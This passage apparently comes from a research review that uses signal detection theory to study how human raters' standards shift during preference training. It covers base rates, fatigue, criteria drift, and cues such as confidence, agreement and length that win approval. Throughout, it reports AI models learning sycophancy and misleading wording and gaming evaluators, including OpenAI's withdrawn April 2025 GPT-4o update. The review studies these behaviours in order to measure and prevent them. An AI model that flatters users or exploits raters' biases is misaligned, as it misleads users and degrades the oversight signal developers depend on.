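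The experiment also involved only 45 evaluators and two small models that were far behind the leading systems of 2026. Stronger models are right more often and their mistakes may take more skill to find, so we can't assume the estimates of d′ apply to them. Wen and colleagues suggest testing evaluators with different abilities and time limits. Evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, and part of the loss might disappear if they had half an hour.

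### Approval without accuracy

Later work has compared approval on other tasks before and after training. *Machine Bullshit (2025)* reports that more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5 after RLHF, an increase of 48% over the baseline. In a marketplace test, four kinds of misleading language became much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). On questions about politics, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and unverified claims and paltering by around 4% each.

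These figures fit the view that training for approval makes outputs more misleading, and they extend it beyond reading passages and code. They do not measure sensitivity, because evaluators may have missed the misleading statements, or noticed them and given a 5 because the response was pleasant or useful in other ways. A response can also contain empty rhetoric and still be right. Even if the share of correct responses, p, were known, the approval rate would give only the total pH + (1 − p)F, and many different pairs of hit rate H and false approval rate F produce the same total. To choose between them, a researcher needs to know which approved responses were wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

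## How raters' standards move

Approval can rise because raters have lowered their threshold, whether or not the outputs have improved. People change how much evidence they require when mistakes become rare, when a session runs long, or when recent outputs make the next one look better or worse by comparison. As a policy improves, some of these influences should make raters more lenient and others stricter. Changes in the outputs can also shift c even if the threshold doesn't move, so the most useful experiments are those in which researchers controlled what people saw.

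### The best criterion for each base rate

The best threshold depends on the base rate and the stakes. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, and let a false approval cost w times as much as rejecting a correct output. Under equal variance, evidence at a distance x above the midpoint multiplies the odds of correctness, p / (1 − p), by e^(d′x). The rater should approve when the result exceeds w, so

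best c = [ln((1 − p) / p) + ln w] / d′

The table applies this to a rater with Rater A's sensitivity of 1.37 and equal costs.

| Outputs that are correct | Best c | Correct outputs approved | Incorrect outputs approved | Accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 377 of 500 |
| 70% | −0.62 | 90% | 47% | 79% | 158 of 300 |
| 90% | −1.60 | 99% | 82% | 91% | 18 of 100 |
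| 95% | −2.15 | 99.8% | 93% | 95% | 4 of 50 |

When the share of correct outputs rises from 50% to 90%, the criterion that maximizes accuracy has the rater approve 82% of the incorrect ones, because correct outputs now outnumber incorrect ones nine to one. Out of 1,000 outputs, a rater who kept c at 0 would catch 57 more errors but wrongly reject 212 more correct outputs, and accuracy would be 75% instead of 91%. The 91% is only slightly better than the 90% a rater would reach by approving everything without reading it.

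These verdicts are of little use for finding the policy's remaining errors, because the rater rejects only 18 of the 100 incorrect outputs, along with 10 correct ones. A reward model can still learn from the difference between 82% and 99% approval, but it needs many more verdicts. When half the outputs are correct, each verdict supplies on average 0.19 bits of information about whether the output is correct. When 90% are correct, a verdict made with the best c supplies 0.037 bits, so the developer needs about five verdicts to learn as much as one provided before. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because there is less to learn about each output when nearly all of them are correct. But a rater who kept c at 0 would supply 0.072 bits per verdict, about twice as much, despite being right far less often.

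A developer who pays raters for accuracy therefore rewards them for overlooking errors once the policy is good. To keep the best c at 0 when 90% of outputs are correct, the developer would have to penalize a false approval nine times as heavily as a false rejection. The base rate shifts the best c further when sensitivity is lower. If training also halved d′, the best c would be −3.2, and the rater would approve 99.8% of incorrect outputs.

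This describes a rater who knows the base rate and adjusts to it perfectly. Real raters have to guess the base rate from what they see, and they may do something else entirely, such as comparing each output with the ones before it.

### Feedback that depends on earlier behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 to +50, labeled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

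The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples of each. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog behaved like the "alright" one, avoiding the green squares but taking a longer route than necessary, so all participants saw the same first step. They gave that step mean feedback of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Only the group with the bad dog differed reliably from the other two.

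One explanation is perceptual contrast, in which a mediocre act looks better after worse ones. Deliberate teaching explains the result at least as well. Participants could clearly see where the dog had stepped, and they knew the best route. Their job was to change the dog's behaviour, and they used the slider to give treats and shocks, not to rate quality. A sensible trainer rewards a bad dog for a step in the right direction and stops once the dog can do better, a strategy that MacGlashan and colleagues call policy shaping. Neither explanation predicts milder feedback for the good dog than for the middling one, but that difference was not statistically significant. Asking people to rate the step, with no dog to train, would help to separate the two explanations.

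The paper models such feedback with the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

advantage of an action = expected return after the action − expected return under the current policy

The advantage is always zero when averaged over the policy's own actions, so raters who judged actions by their advantage would never seem more satisfied on average, however much the policy improved.

A similar rater in the detection model approves any output that looks better than the policy's average output. This rater's criterion is (p − ½)d′, where p is the share of outputs that are correct. With a d′ of 1.37, the criterion rises from 0 to +0.55 as p goes from 50% to 90%. The next table compares three raters with this d′ when p is 90%, assuming that only the mix of correct and incorrect outputs has changed.

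| How the rater sets the threshold | c | Correct outputs approved | Incorrect outputs approved | All outputs approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old one | 0 | 75% | 25% | 70% | 75% |
| Maximizes accuracy | −1.60 | 99% | 82% | 97% | 91% |
| Uses the policy's average output | +0.55 | 55% | 11% | 51% | 59% |

The rater who compares outputs with the average has gone from approving 50% of them at the start to 51% now. A reward model fitted to thumbs up and down from both periods would score the later outputs hardly any higher, even though the share of errors had fallen from a half to a tenth.

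MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated a related mistake on a robot trained with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed score for each action. The trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, and taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. One reward was less than the total the algorithm had learned to predict, so the algorithm lowered its estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot drove off. The researchers' own algorithm treats any reward as a sign that the behaviour was better than usual, and it didn't make this mistake. The robot trials are only a demonstration, since one of the researchers did all the training.

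Thresholds of this kind affect approvals, scores and ties. In a forced choice between two outputs, they cancel.

### When errors become rare

Psychologists have studied how people detect rare targets for decades because radiologists and airport screeners look for things that are almost never there. In these experiments, "yes" means reporting the target. For someone rating a good policy, the rare target is an incorrect output, so an observer who becomes reluctant to say "yes" corresponds to a rater who becomes lenient.

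*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%. Some of these misses may be slips of the finger, since observers in another experiment caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last response.

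Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion moved toward "absent" by 1.80 times the standard deviation between participants. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. More than half of the eligible results came with too little data to include. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt. A rater who behaved like these observers would become more lenient as the policy improved, in line with the formula for the best criterion.

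Other experiments have found the reverse. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began to reduce the share that came from the blue half of the range, from 50% to 6%. Students then started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. This happened even when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer, or were told to stay consistent, with or without a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. When blue dots became more common instead, the effect reversed.

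The last of the seven studies most resembles a preference rater's work. Eighty-four students played the part of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of the students, the researchers cut the share of unethical proposals from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students were rejecting ambiguous proposals that they would have accepted at the start, while the other half's judgments had not changed. A separate group had rated every proposal in advance, so the students' standards must have changed. Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, because no verdict on an ambiguous proposal is objectively right.

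By analogy, raters would start rejecting borderline answers once the clearly bad ones had disappeared. Their c would rise, even though the best criterion given by the formula would fall.

Which way people's standards move seems to depend on whether they learn if their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, gave the dot task to 60 people online, each with and without feedback after every answer. Partway through, the share of dots from the blue half dropped from 50% to 10%. People then called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it, while d′ stayed largely unchanged in both cases.

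Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behaviour steady but can only monitor what they see. Without feedback, someone may notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate by saying it more. With feedback, they also see their errors, and when blue is rare most errors are false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying "blue". In a second experiment, with shapes, people broadened the category only when they did the condition without feedback first. Those who had feedback first kept the cautious standard they had learned from it.

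A preference rater rarely gets feedback on each verdict, since a developer who knew the right answer would hardly need the rater. This lack of feedback suggests that raters will become stricter, but in more practical tasks the broadening is weak or absent. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed judgments of skin lesions by 803 users of a medical labelling app. Each block had 80 images, of which either 50% or 20% showed melanoma. With feedback, people became clearly more reluctant to report melanoma when it was rarer. Without feedback, the criterion moved slightly the other way, from 0.34 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* examined the same question for cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues, it found a robust shift with feedback and no significant shift without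 it, in both experts and novices.

In the skin-lesion study, people reported melanoma more readily after a block with feedback in which it was common, and less readily after one in which it was rare. The length of the break between blocks made no significant difference, even when the next block was on another day. Blocks without feedback had little or no lasting effect. If the result carries over to rating AI output, training new raters with feedback on a set full of errors will make them stricter in their later work, and training them on a set with few errors will make them more lenient.

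### Long sessions

Fatigue could raise or lower a rater's criterion, make the evidence less clear to them, or both. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, to simulate watching a radar screen. Detections fell by 10% to 15% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Researchers have debated ever since whether people in such tasks see the signals less well or just report them less readily.

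Most of the evidence favours a change in reporting, because in most studies false alarms fall along with detections and d′ hardly changes. But in 1977 Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies argued that sensitivity does fall when observers have to compare each item with a standard held in memory and items arrive quickly, at about 24 a minute or more. Later work found that sensitivity can also fall when items arrive more slowly, if they are hard to tell apart.

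Raters don't read 24 chatbot answers a minute, so the evidence from fast tasks has little bearing on them. The findings on difficulty and memory may matter more. A rater who gives a thumbs up or down has to remember what counts as good enough, while a rater with two answers side by side can compare them directly. If the findings on memory carry over to raters, long sessions should harm ratings of single answers more than comparisons.

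*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a different account, in which people disengage more often when targets are rare and miss whatever appears in the meantime. A researcher using a detection analysis could mistake these lapses for both a change of threshold and extra noise on every item. Suppose Rater A stops paying attention for 20% of outputs and approves them by default. Their hit rate rises from 80% to 84% and their false approval rate from 30% to 44%. The calculated d′ falls from 1.37 to 1.15 and c from −0.16 to −0.42, although Rater A judges every output they read exactly as before. New instructions about how strict to be would not fix this, but shorter sessions might.

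### When the meaning of "good" changes

Raters change how much evidence they require before calling an output good, and they also change what they count as good. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named the second change "criteria drift" after watching nine developers build automatic checks for GPT-3.5's outputs. The model had to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. The developers chose criteria, graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and talked through their reasoning for up to 40 minutes.

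Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had decided that everything the model listed must be a proper noun, but after seeing how often it broke this rule, both wanted to require this of only most items. Another developer noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the developer said. But one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

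The change from "all" to "most" resembles a lower threshold, which a researcher could describe with c. A new criterion instead changes which outputs count as correct. Suppose Rater A adopts a standard that reverses the gold label for 10% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones, and applies it as accurately as the old one. Scored against the old labels, the hit rate falls to 75% and the false approval rate rises to 35%. The measured d′ drops from 1.37 to 1.06, and c barely moves. A developer would see a rater who had become less accurate, when in fact the rater and the developer now disagree about which outputs are correct. Having raters compare outputs doesn't avoid this problem, because a rater with a new idea of quality will prefer different outputs.

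Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the developers' criteria, because the developers kept adapting them to the model's outputs. They compare the developers to teachers who revise a grading rubric as common errors emerge, and suggest that evaluators may need to regrade earlier outputs after a revision. Their evidence is a small set of interviews without gold labels, so it shows that experienced people revise their criteria, but not how often they do so or whether the new criteria were better.

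*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar drift among domain experts who had written down their criteria before seeing any outputs. It raises the question of whether they were improving their standards or fitting them to the particular outputs they saw. In preference training, a rater who learns to notice a new kind of error becomes more useful to the developer. But if raters come to accept a fault because the model always produces it, their ratings no longer provide the signal that could remove it.

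### Distress as a possible cause

Raters' working conditions might also affect what they prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes the hypothesis that sustained strain makes raters favour responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation before any advice, and includes a plan for testing it. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see large amounts of violent and abusive material with little support. The article does not claim to have direct evidence that preference raters changed in this way.

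The article does explain how such a change could pass through training into the model. If a fraction f of verdicts come from raters under strain, and strain makes them more likely to pick the validating response by δ, then that response's overall share of verdicts rises by f × δ. With the article's illustrative values of 20% and 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the validating response 0.12 higher than its rival. At a pressure of λ = 4, the strongest in the earlier worked example, that difference multiplies the ratio of validating to rival responses by about 1.6.

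Collecting more verdicts under the same conditions would not remove the shift in raters' standards. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and frequent exposure to disturbing prompts may also shift together, which makes the effect harder to measure. In the article's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are only as precise as 48 independent raters.

The most direct of the five predictions is that raters' preference for validating responses will grow with their cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires companies' private records. The other four concern the behaviour of trained models, which outsiders can examine. One is that models will show the validating style mainly on prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss. But a company might have designed its model to behave that way, or instructed it to in a system prompt, so confirming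 these predictions would be only weak evidence about the raters.

### Evidence from preference raters

None of these experiments tracked d′ or c over time in people labelling outputs for preference training. The prediction that raters become more lenient as errors become rarer comes from studies of visual search and medical images. The opposite prediction, that they become stricter, comes from studies in which students judged dots, faces and research proposals. MacGlashan and colleagues studied people training a learner, but it was a simulated dog with scripted behaviour. The developers in Shankar and colleagues' study graded real language-model outputs, but for automatic checks rather than training. No one has tested the distress hypothesis on preference raters.

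The experiment by Wen and colleagues on reading and programming doesn't show whether raters' thresholds change when the base rate rises, because the researchers deliberately removed that rise to isolate the effect of the outputs.

Existing preference data can't easily settle the question either. Timestamps are often available, but rater identifiers are less reliable, and records of workload and earlier assignments are usually missing. Even a complete record wouldn't separate the effects of changes in the raters from those of changes in the outputs unless it included anchor items.

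## Features that win approval without quality

A rater can be strict about most outputs and lenient toward those that are confident, long or flattering. A single threshold can't describe such a rater, but the detection model can if the evidence is a weighted sum of several visible features. In this version, a feature that used to indicate quality can stop doing so because a policy has been trained on it.

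### Evidence from several cues

In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens made of cues. People can't observe a stranger's intelligence directly, so they infer it from cues such as vocabulary and speed of reply. Each cue has a validity, meaning how closely it tracks the truth, and a utilization, meaning how heavily the judge relies on it. Judgments go wrong when people rely on a cue more or less than its validity warrants.

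For a rater, the model becomes

evidence = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + noise

where the x's are cues and the w's are the rater's weights. Suppose the cues are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 among correct outputs and also among incorrect ones. Let g₁ be how much higher the first cue is, on average, in correct outputs, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Then

d′ = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …) / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + σ²)

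and the best weights are proportional to the gaps g. A noiseless rater who uses one cue with a gap of 1 has a d′ of 1. Giving equal weight to a second cue with no gap lowers d′ to 0.71, because the second cue adds only noise. If the second cue is half a standard deviation higher in incorrect outputs, d′ falls to 0.35.

Pairwise comparisons don't solve this problem, because a bonus for long outputs doesn't cancel when one output is longer than the other.

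### How a valid cue loses its validity

Suppose a rater uses two cues. One is the output's substance, which separates correct from incorrect outputs by one standard deviation. The other is whether the output includes a step-by-step explanation. At first, 80% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones include one. When there is an explanation, the rater adds 2.23 to the evidence from substance, and the rater approves any output whose total exceeds 1.25. If half the outputs are correct, no other weight or threshold would make this rater more accurate.

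The reweighting model multiplies the odds of any feature that raises the score by the same factor in correct and incorrect outputs. When training rewards explanations, they become more common in both groups, but the gap narrows because most correct outputs already have one. In the table, the substance of the outputs doesn't change, and the rater's weight and threshold stay the same in the first three rows.

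| Stage | Correct / incorrect outputs with an explanation | Hit rate | False approval rate | d′ | c | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% / 30% | 79% | 23% | 1.53 | −0.04 | 78% |
| Odds multiplied by 5 | 95% / 68% | 90% | 48% | 1.32 | −0.61 | 71% |
| Every output has one | 100% / 100% | 93% | 68% | 1.00 | −0.98 | 62% |
| Same, but the rater ignores explanations | 100% / 100% | 69% | 31% | 1.00 | 0 | 69% |

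The rater seems to become both less discerning and more lenient. The lost sensitivity cannot be recovered, because explanations no longer carry any information and only the substance is left to judge. The leniency can be avoided, and a rater who stopped giving credit for explanations would regain seven points of accuracy.

An auditor who split the outputs by cue could discover that the rater hasn't changed, only the mix of outputs. In each of the first three rows, the rater approves 68% of incorrect outputs that have an explanation and 4% of any that don't.

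### Confident wording

The clearest evidence that raters reward confidence comes from an early experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each output contained various kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

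| Instructed style | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error that crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive outputs, compared with up to 57% in cautious ones. The sample had only about 60 outputs per style, too few to establish that assertive outputs were wrong more often. Crowdworkers underestimated the errors by 22 points in assertive outputs and 5 points in cautious ones, a difference of a little over two standard errors.

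Crowdworkers passed more of the assertive outputs, although the researchers found fewer of them free of errors. A bonus for confidence would produce this pattern, but without a hit rate for each style, nobody can say how much of it came from a lower threshold for confident text and how much from lost sensitivity.

Asking raters to judge accuracy separately doesn't necessarily remove the bonus. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some outputs with the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but also marked more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected the specific judgments. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers and experts rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than ones that were too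 short or ungrammatical. Rating several dimensions separately made AI judges more accurate about facts, but the paper reports no significant improvement for crowdworkers.

People who study the subject also miss errors in fluent text. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had three academic researchers evaluate four chatbots' answers over three rounds. Two analysts judged the same answers and then examined the evaluations. The evaluators treated length and the number of references as signs of quality, often without asking whether the references were relevant. They also confused the criteria, for example by lowering an answer's correctness score because it lacked depth.

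The prompts in the last round contained false premises. One was a question about what had changed in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported a problem.

This study describes how errors get past evaluators better than it measures how often they do. All the evaluators belonged to the research team, and they never saw the same content in a plainer style. Oliveira and colleagues also report that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks grew denser, but the questions and evaluation forms changed between rounds, so fatigue is only one possible reason. The made-up quotations in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues probably worked in much the same way, by appearing to provide support.

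### Agreement with the user

Another cue is whether an answer agrees with the person who asked. Researchers use "sycophancy" for agreement or flattery that the facts don't justify. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) estimated how much weight raters gave to agreement in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on those features correctly predicted the rater's choice for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

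Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature shifted the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so agreement added at most about 0.2 standard deviations of evidence under Thurstone's model.

Training can amplify a small bonus. By the same calculation as for raters under strain, a shift from 50% to 56% would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer by 2.6 at a pressure of λ = 4.

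Sharma and colleagues also tested whether raters could resist persuasive agreement. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, showed five crowdworkers an answer that explained the mistake and one that endorsed it. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For each endorsing answer, the researchers used the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096, so the comparison tested raters against very persuasive falsehoods that an ordinary model might rarely write.

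However, if most of what users claim is true, raters who favour agreeing answers may simply be favouring correct ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by having an AI judge classify users' claims into categories such as valid, invalid and contested, and score how far each answer agreed with the user. The margin in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

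| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena's users | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment's annotators | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In the first two datasets, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 59% of pairs where the answers differed. In Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, the figure was 52%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and so teach it to models. They also found sources of inappropriate agreement outside human preference data. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised such agreement by about seven percentage points.

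Their results do not rule out the problem in the worked example. If users' claims in the training data are mostly true, agreement is a valid cue to quality in that data, and a reward model can learn to score it highly. The policy can then learn to agree with all claims, including false ones.

The column for invalid moral claims also suggests that the labeller's role may matter. Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes training more sycophantic, since people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that agree with it, while an independent rater may not. The gap between +23.4% and +3.4% fits their conjecture, but it isn't a clean test because the two groups also judged different questions and models.

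Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that works even if the labels stay biased. It subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief, just large enough to keep training from making such agreement more common. They prove that the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would produce among all policies that meet this condition. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy can also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

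### Length and formatting on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards offer far more votes than any laboratory study, and their operators have estimated how much style affects the results. LMSYS, the research group that launched Chatbot Arena, added style to the Bradley–Terry model in 2024, as it explains in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

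Here β is a model's strength, each z is the normalized difference between the two answers on one feature, and γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. Ranking models by β alone estimates how they would do if their answers matched on these features.

Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text each had a weight of about 0.03 or less. For two equally strong models, a difference of one unit in length therefore gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) made a similar adjustment to an automatic leaderboard by predicting what an AI judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. The adjustment raised the leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, which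 suggests that the AI judge had favored long answers more than human voters did.

Later leaderboards show similar preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that on its leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people unconsciously take a delay as a sign of careful thought, though slower models could also be better in ways the analysis didn't measure.

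Tone also affects approval. In 2025 Arena, which now runs the former Chatbot Arena, had an AI model classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When Arena corrected for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell in the ranking. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

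The newest estimates give formatting more weight. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports weights of 0.29 for lists, 0.22 for bold text and 0.17 for length. These come from only 795 votes on different models and questions, so they don't show that people's tastes have changed since 2024. Correcting for style barely changed the correlation between its human ratings and benchmark results, which was 0.73 before and 0.72 after. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses about 137,000 votes on 116 models from compar:IA, a leaderboard backed by the French government. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning.

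None of these leaderboards has gold labels, so the weights show what voters respond to but not whether they were right to. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French data, warns that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully, so some votes may not express a settled preference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

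The GPT-4o update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably added to the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI had earlier said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

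Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the changes could still have encouraged flattery when combined. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score by 0.3 points under the main reward, and two new signals each add 0.2 points for it. With either signal alone, flattery still loses 0.1 points, but with both it gains 0.1, and training begins to favour it.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

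The user trial was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs up and down, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. The thumbs ratings were also one of the new training signals, so a policy that had learned to win approval through flattery would be expected to do well. The expert testers were more useful because they compared the model's behaviour with a written standard.

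In the two days after the release, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback and concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and started a full rollback the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass a test based on approval. How much of the sycophancy came from user feedback is unknown, because OpenAI published no approval rates or error rates and didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal.

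### Users and paid raters

Developers ask paid raters to judge answers against instructions, but a person who clicks a thumbs up in ChatGPT has no such task. They may click because the answer was right, or because it was kind or took their side in an argument. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them.

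If the gold label is correctness, a thumbs up for a flattering falsehood is a false approval. But the user may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it, in which case they were rating their enjoyment rather than the correctness the developer wanted to measure. More time or better tools would not change their vote. By contrast, a rater who believes a confident falsehood has made a mistake, and time to check it might help.

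Users also know things that raters don't, such as whether the code ran or the advice suited their situation. OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. User feedback may therefore be good at detecting answers that failed in practice but poor at detecting those that confirm a mistaken belief. Using paid raters instead avoids some of the problem with mistaken beliefs, but Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were paid to find errors and still missed most of the errors in confident text.

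### Style as part of what people want

One objection is that style is part of quality. Headings make a long answer easier to use, and a frightened person may need a gentle tone. In Arena's data, for example, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because users sometimes ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke. A correction for tone would penalize models that did what the user asked.

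The leaderboards' style corrections can't fully separate the appeal of style from the quality that comes with it. The weight on length includes both any bonus for length itself and the value of what longer answers contain. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which may be both longer and better because of the reasoning. Correcting for length then removes some real quality. The correction also misses any appealing feature that nobody measured.

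A better test of a stylistic feature is how much inaccuracy it can make up for. If two answers are equally correct and a rater prefers the one with clearer headings, the developer loses nothing by training on that preference. In the worked example, an explanation makes up for a deficit of 2.23 standard deviations in substance. That was the right weight while explanations were a good sign of correctness, but far too much once every output had one. Wu and Aji's raters let good grammar and sufficient length make up for false statements, which gave those features too much weight if the purpose was to inform people.

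The objection is strongest for tasks without a correct answer, such as writing a birthday poem. For a medical question, a person may want an answer that is both reassuring and true, but a rater who can't tell whether it is true may reward only the reassurance.

### Tests that change style and keep content

An evaluator stress test changes style deliberately, whereas regression can only estimate its effect from the answers models happened to write. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) alter features such as formatting, check that the meaning is unchanged, and see whether the evaluator's score changes. If a policy's improvement depends on features that shouldn't matter, the test flags this as gaming the evaluator.

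On 1,200 human-annotated language-model outputs, the test caught 78.6% of the cases of gaming, and 74.2% of the cases it flagged were real gaming. Warning signs appeared before quality declined. Using the test to correct training raised the model's win rate in comparisons judged by people by 8.3 percentage points. About a quarter of the flags were false alarms, so a developer would need to investigate each flag before changing the training.

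The same idea works for human raters. A researcher could take correct and incorrect outputs, write a plain and a polished version of each, and show each rater only one of the two versions. Suppose raters approve 80% of correct and 30% of incorrect outputs in the plain version, and 88% and 45% in the polished one. Then d′ falls only slightly, from 1.37 to 1.30, while c falls from −0.16 to −0.52. Polish raises approval about as much as an extra 0.37 standard deviations of evidence that the output is correct. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs in each version, the change in c would be about 2.6 standard errors.

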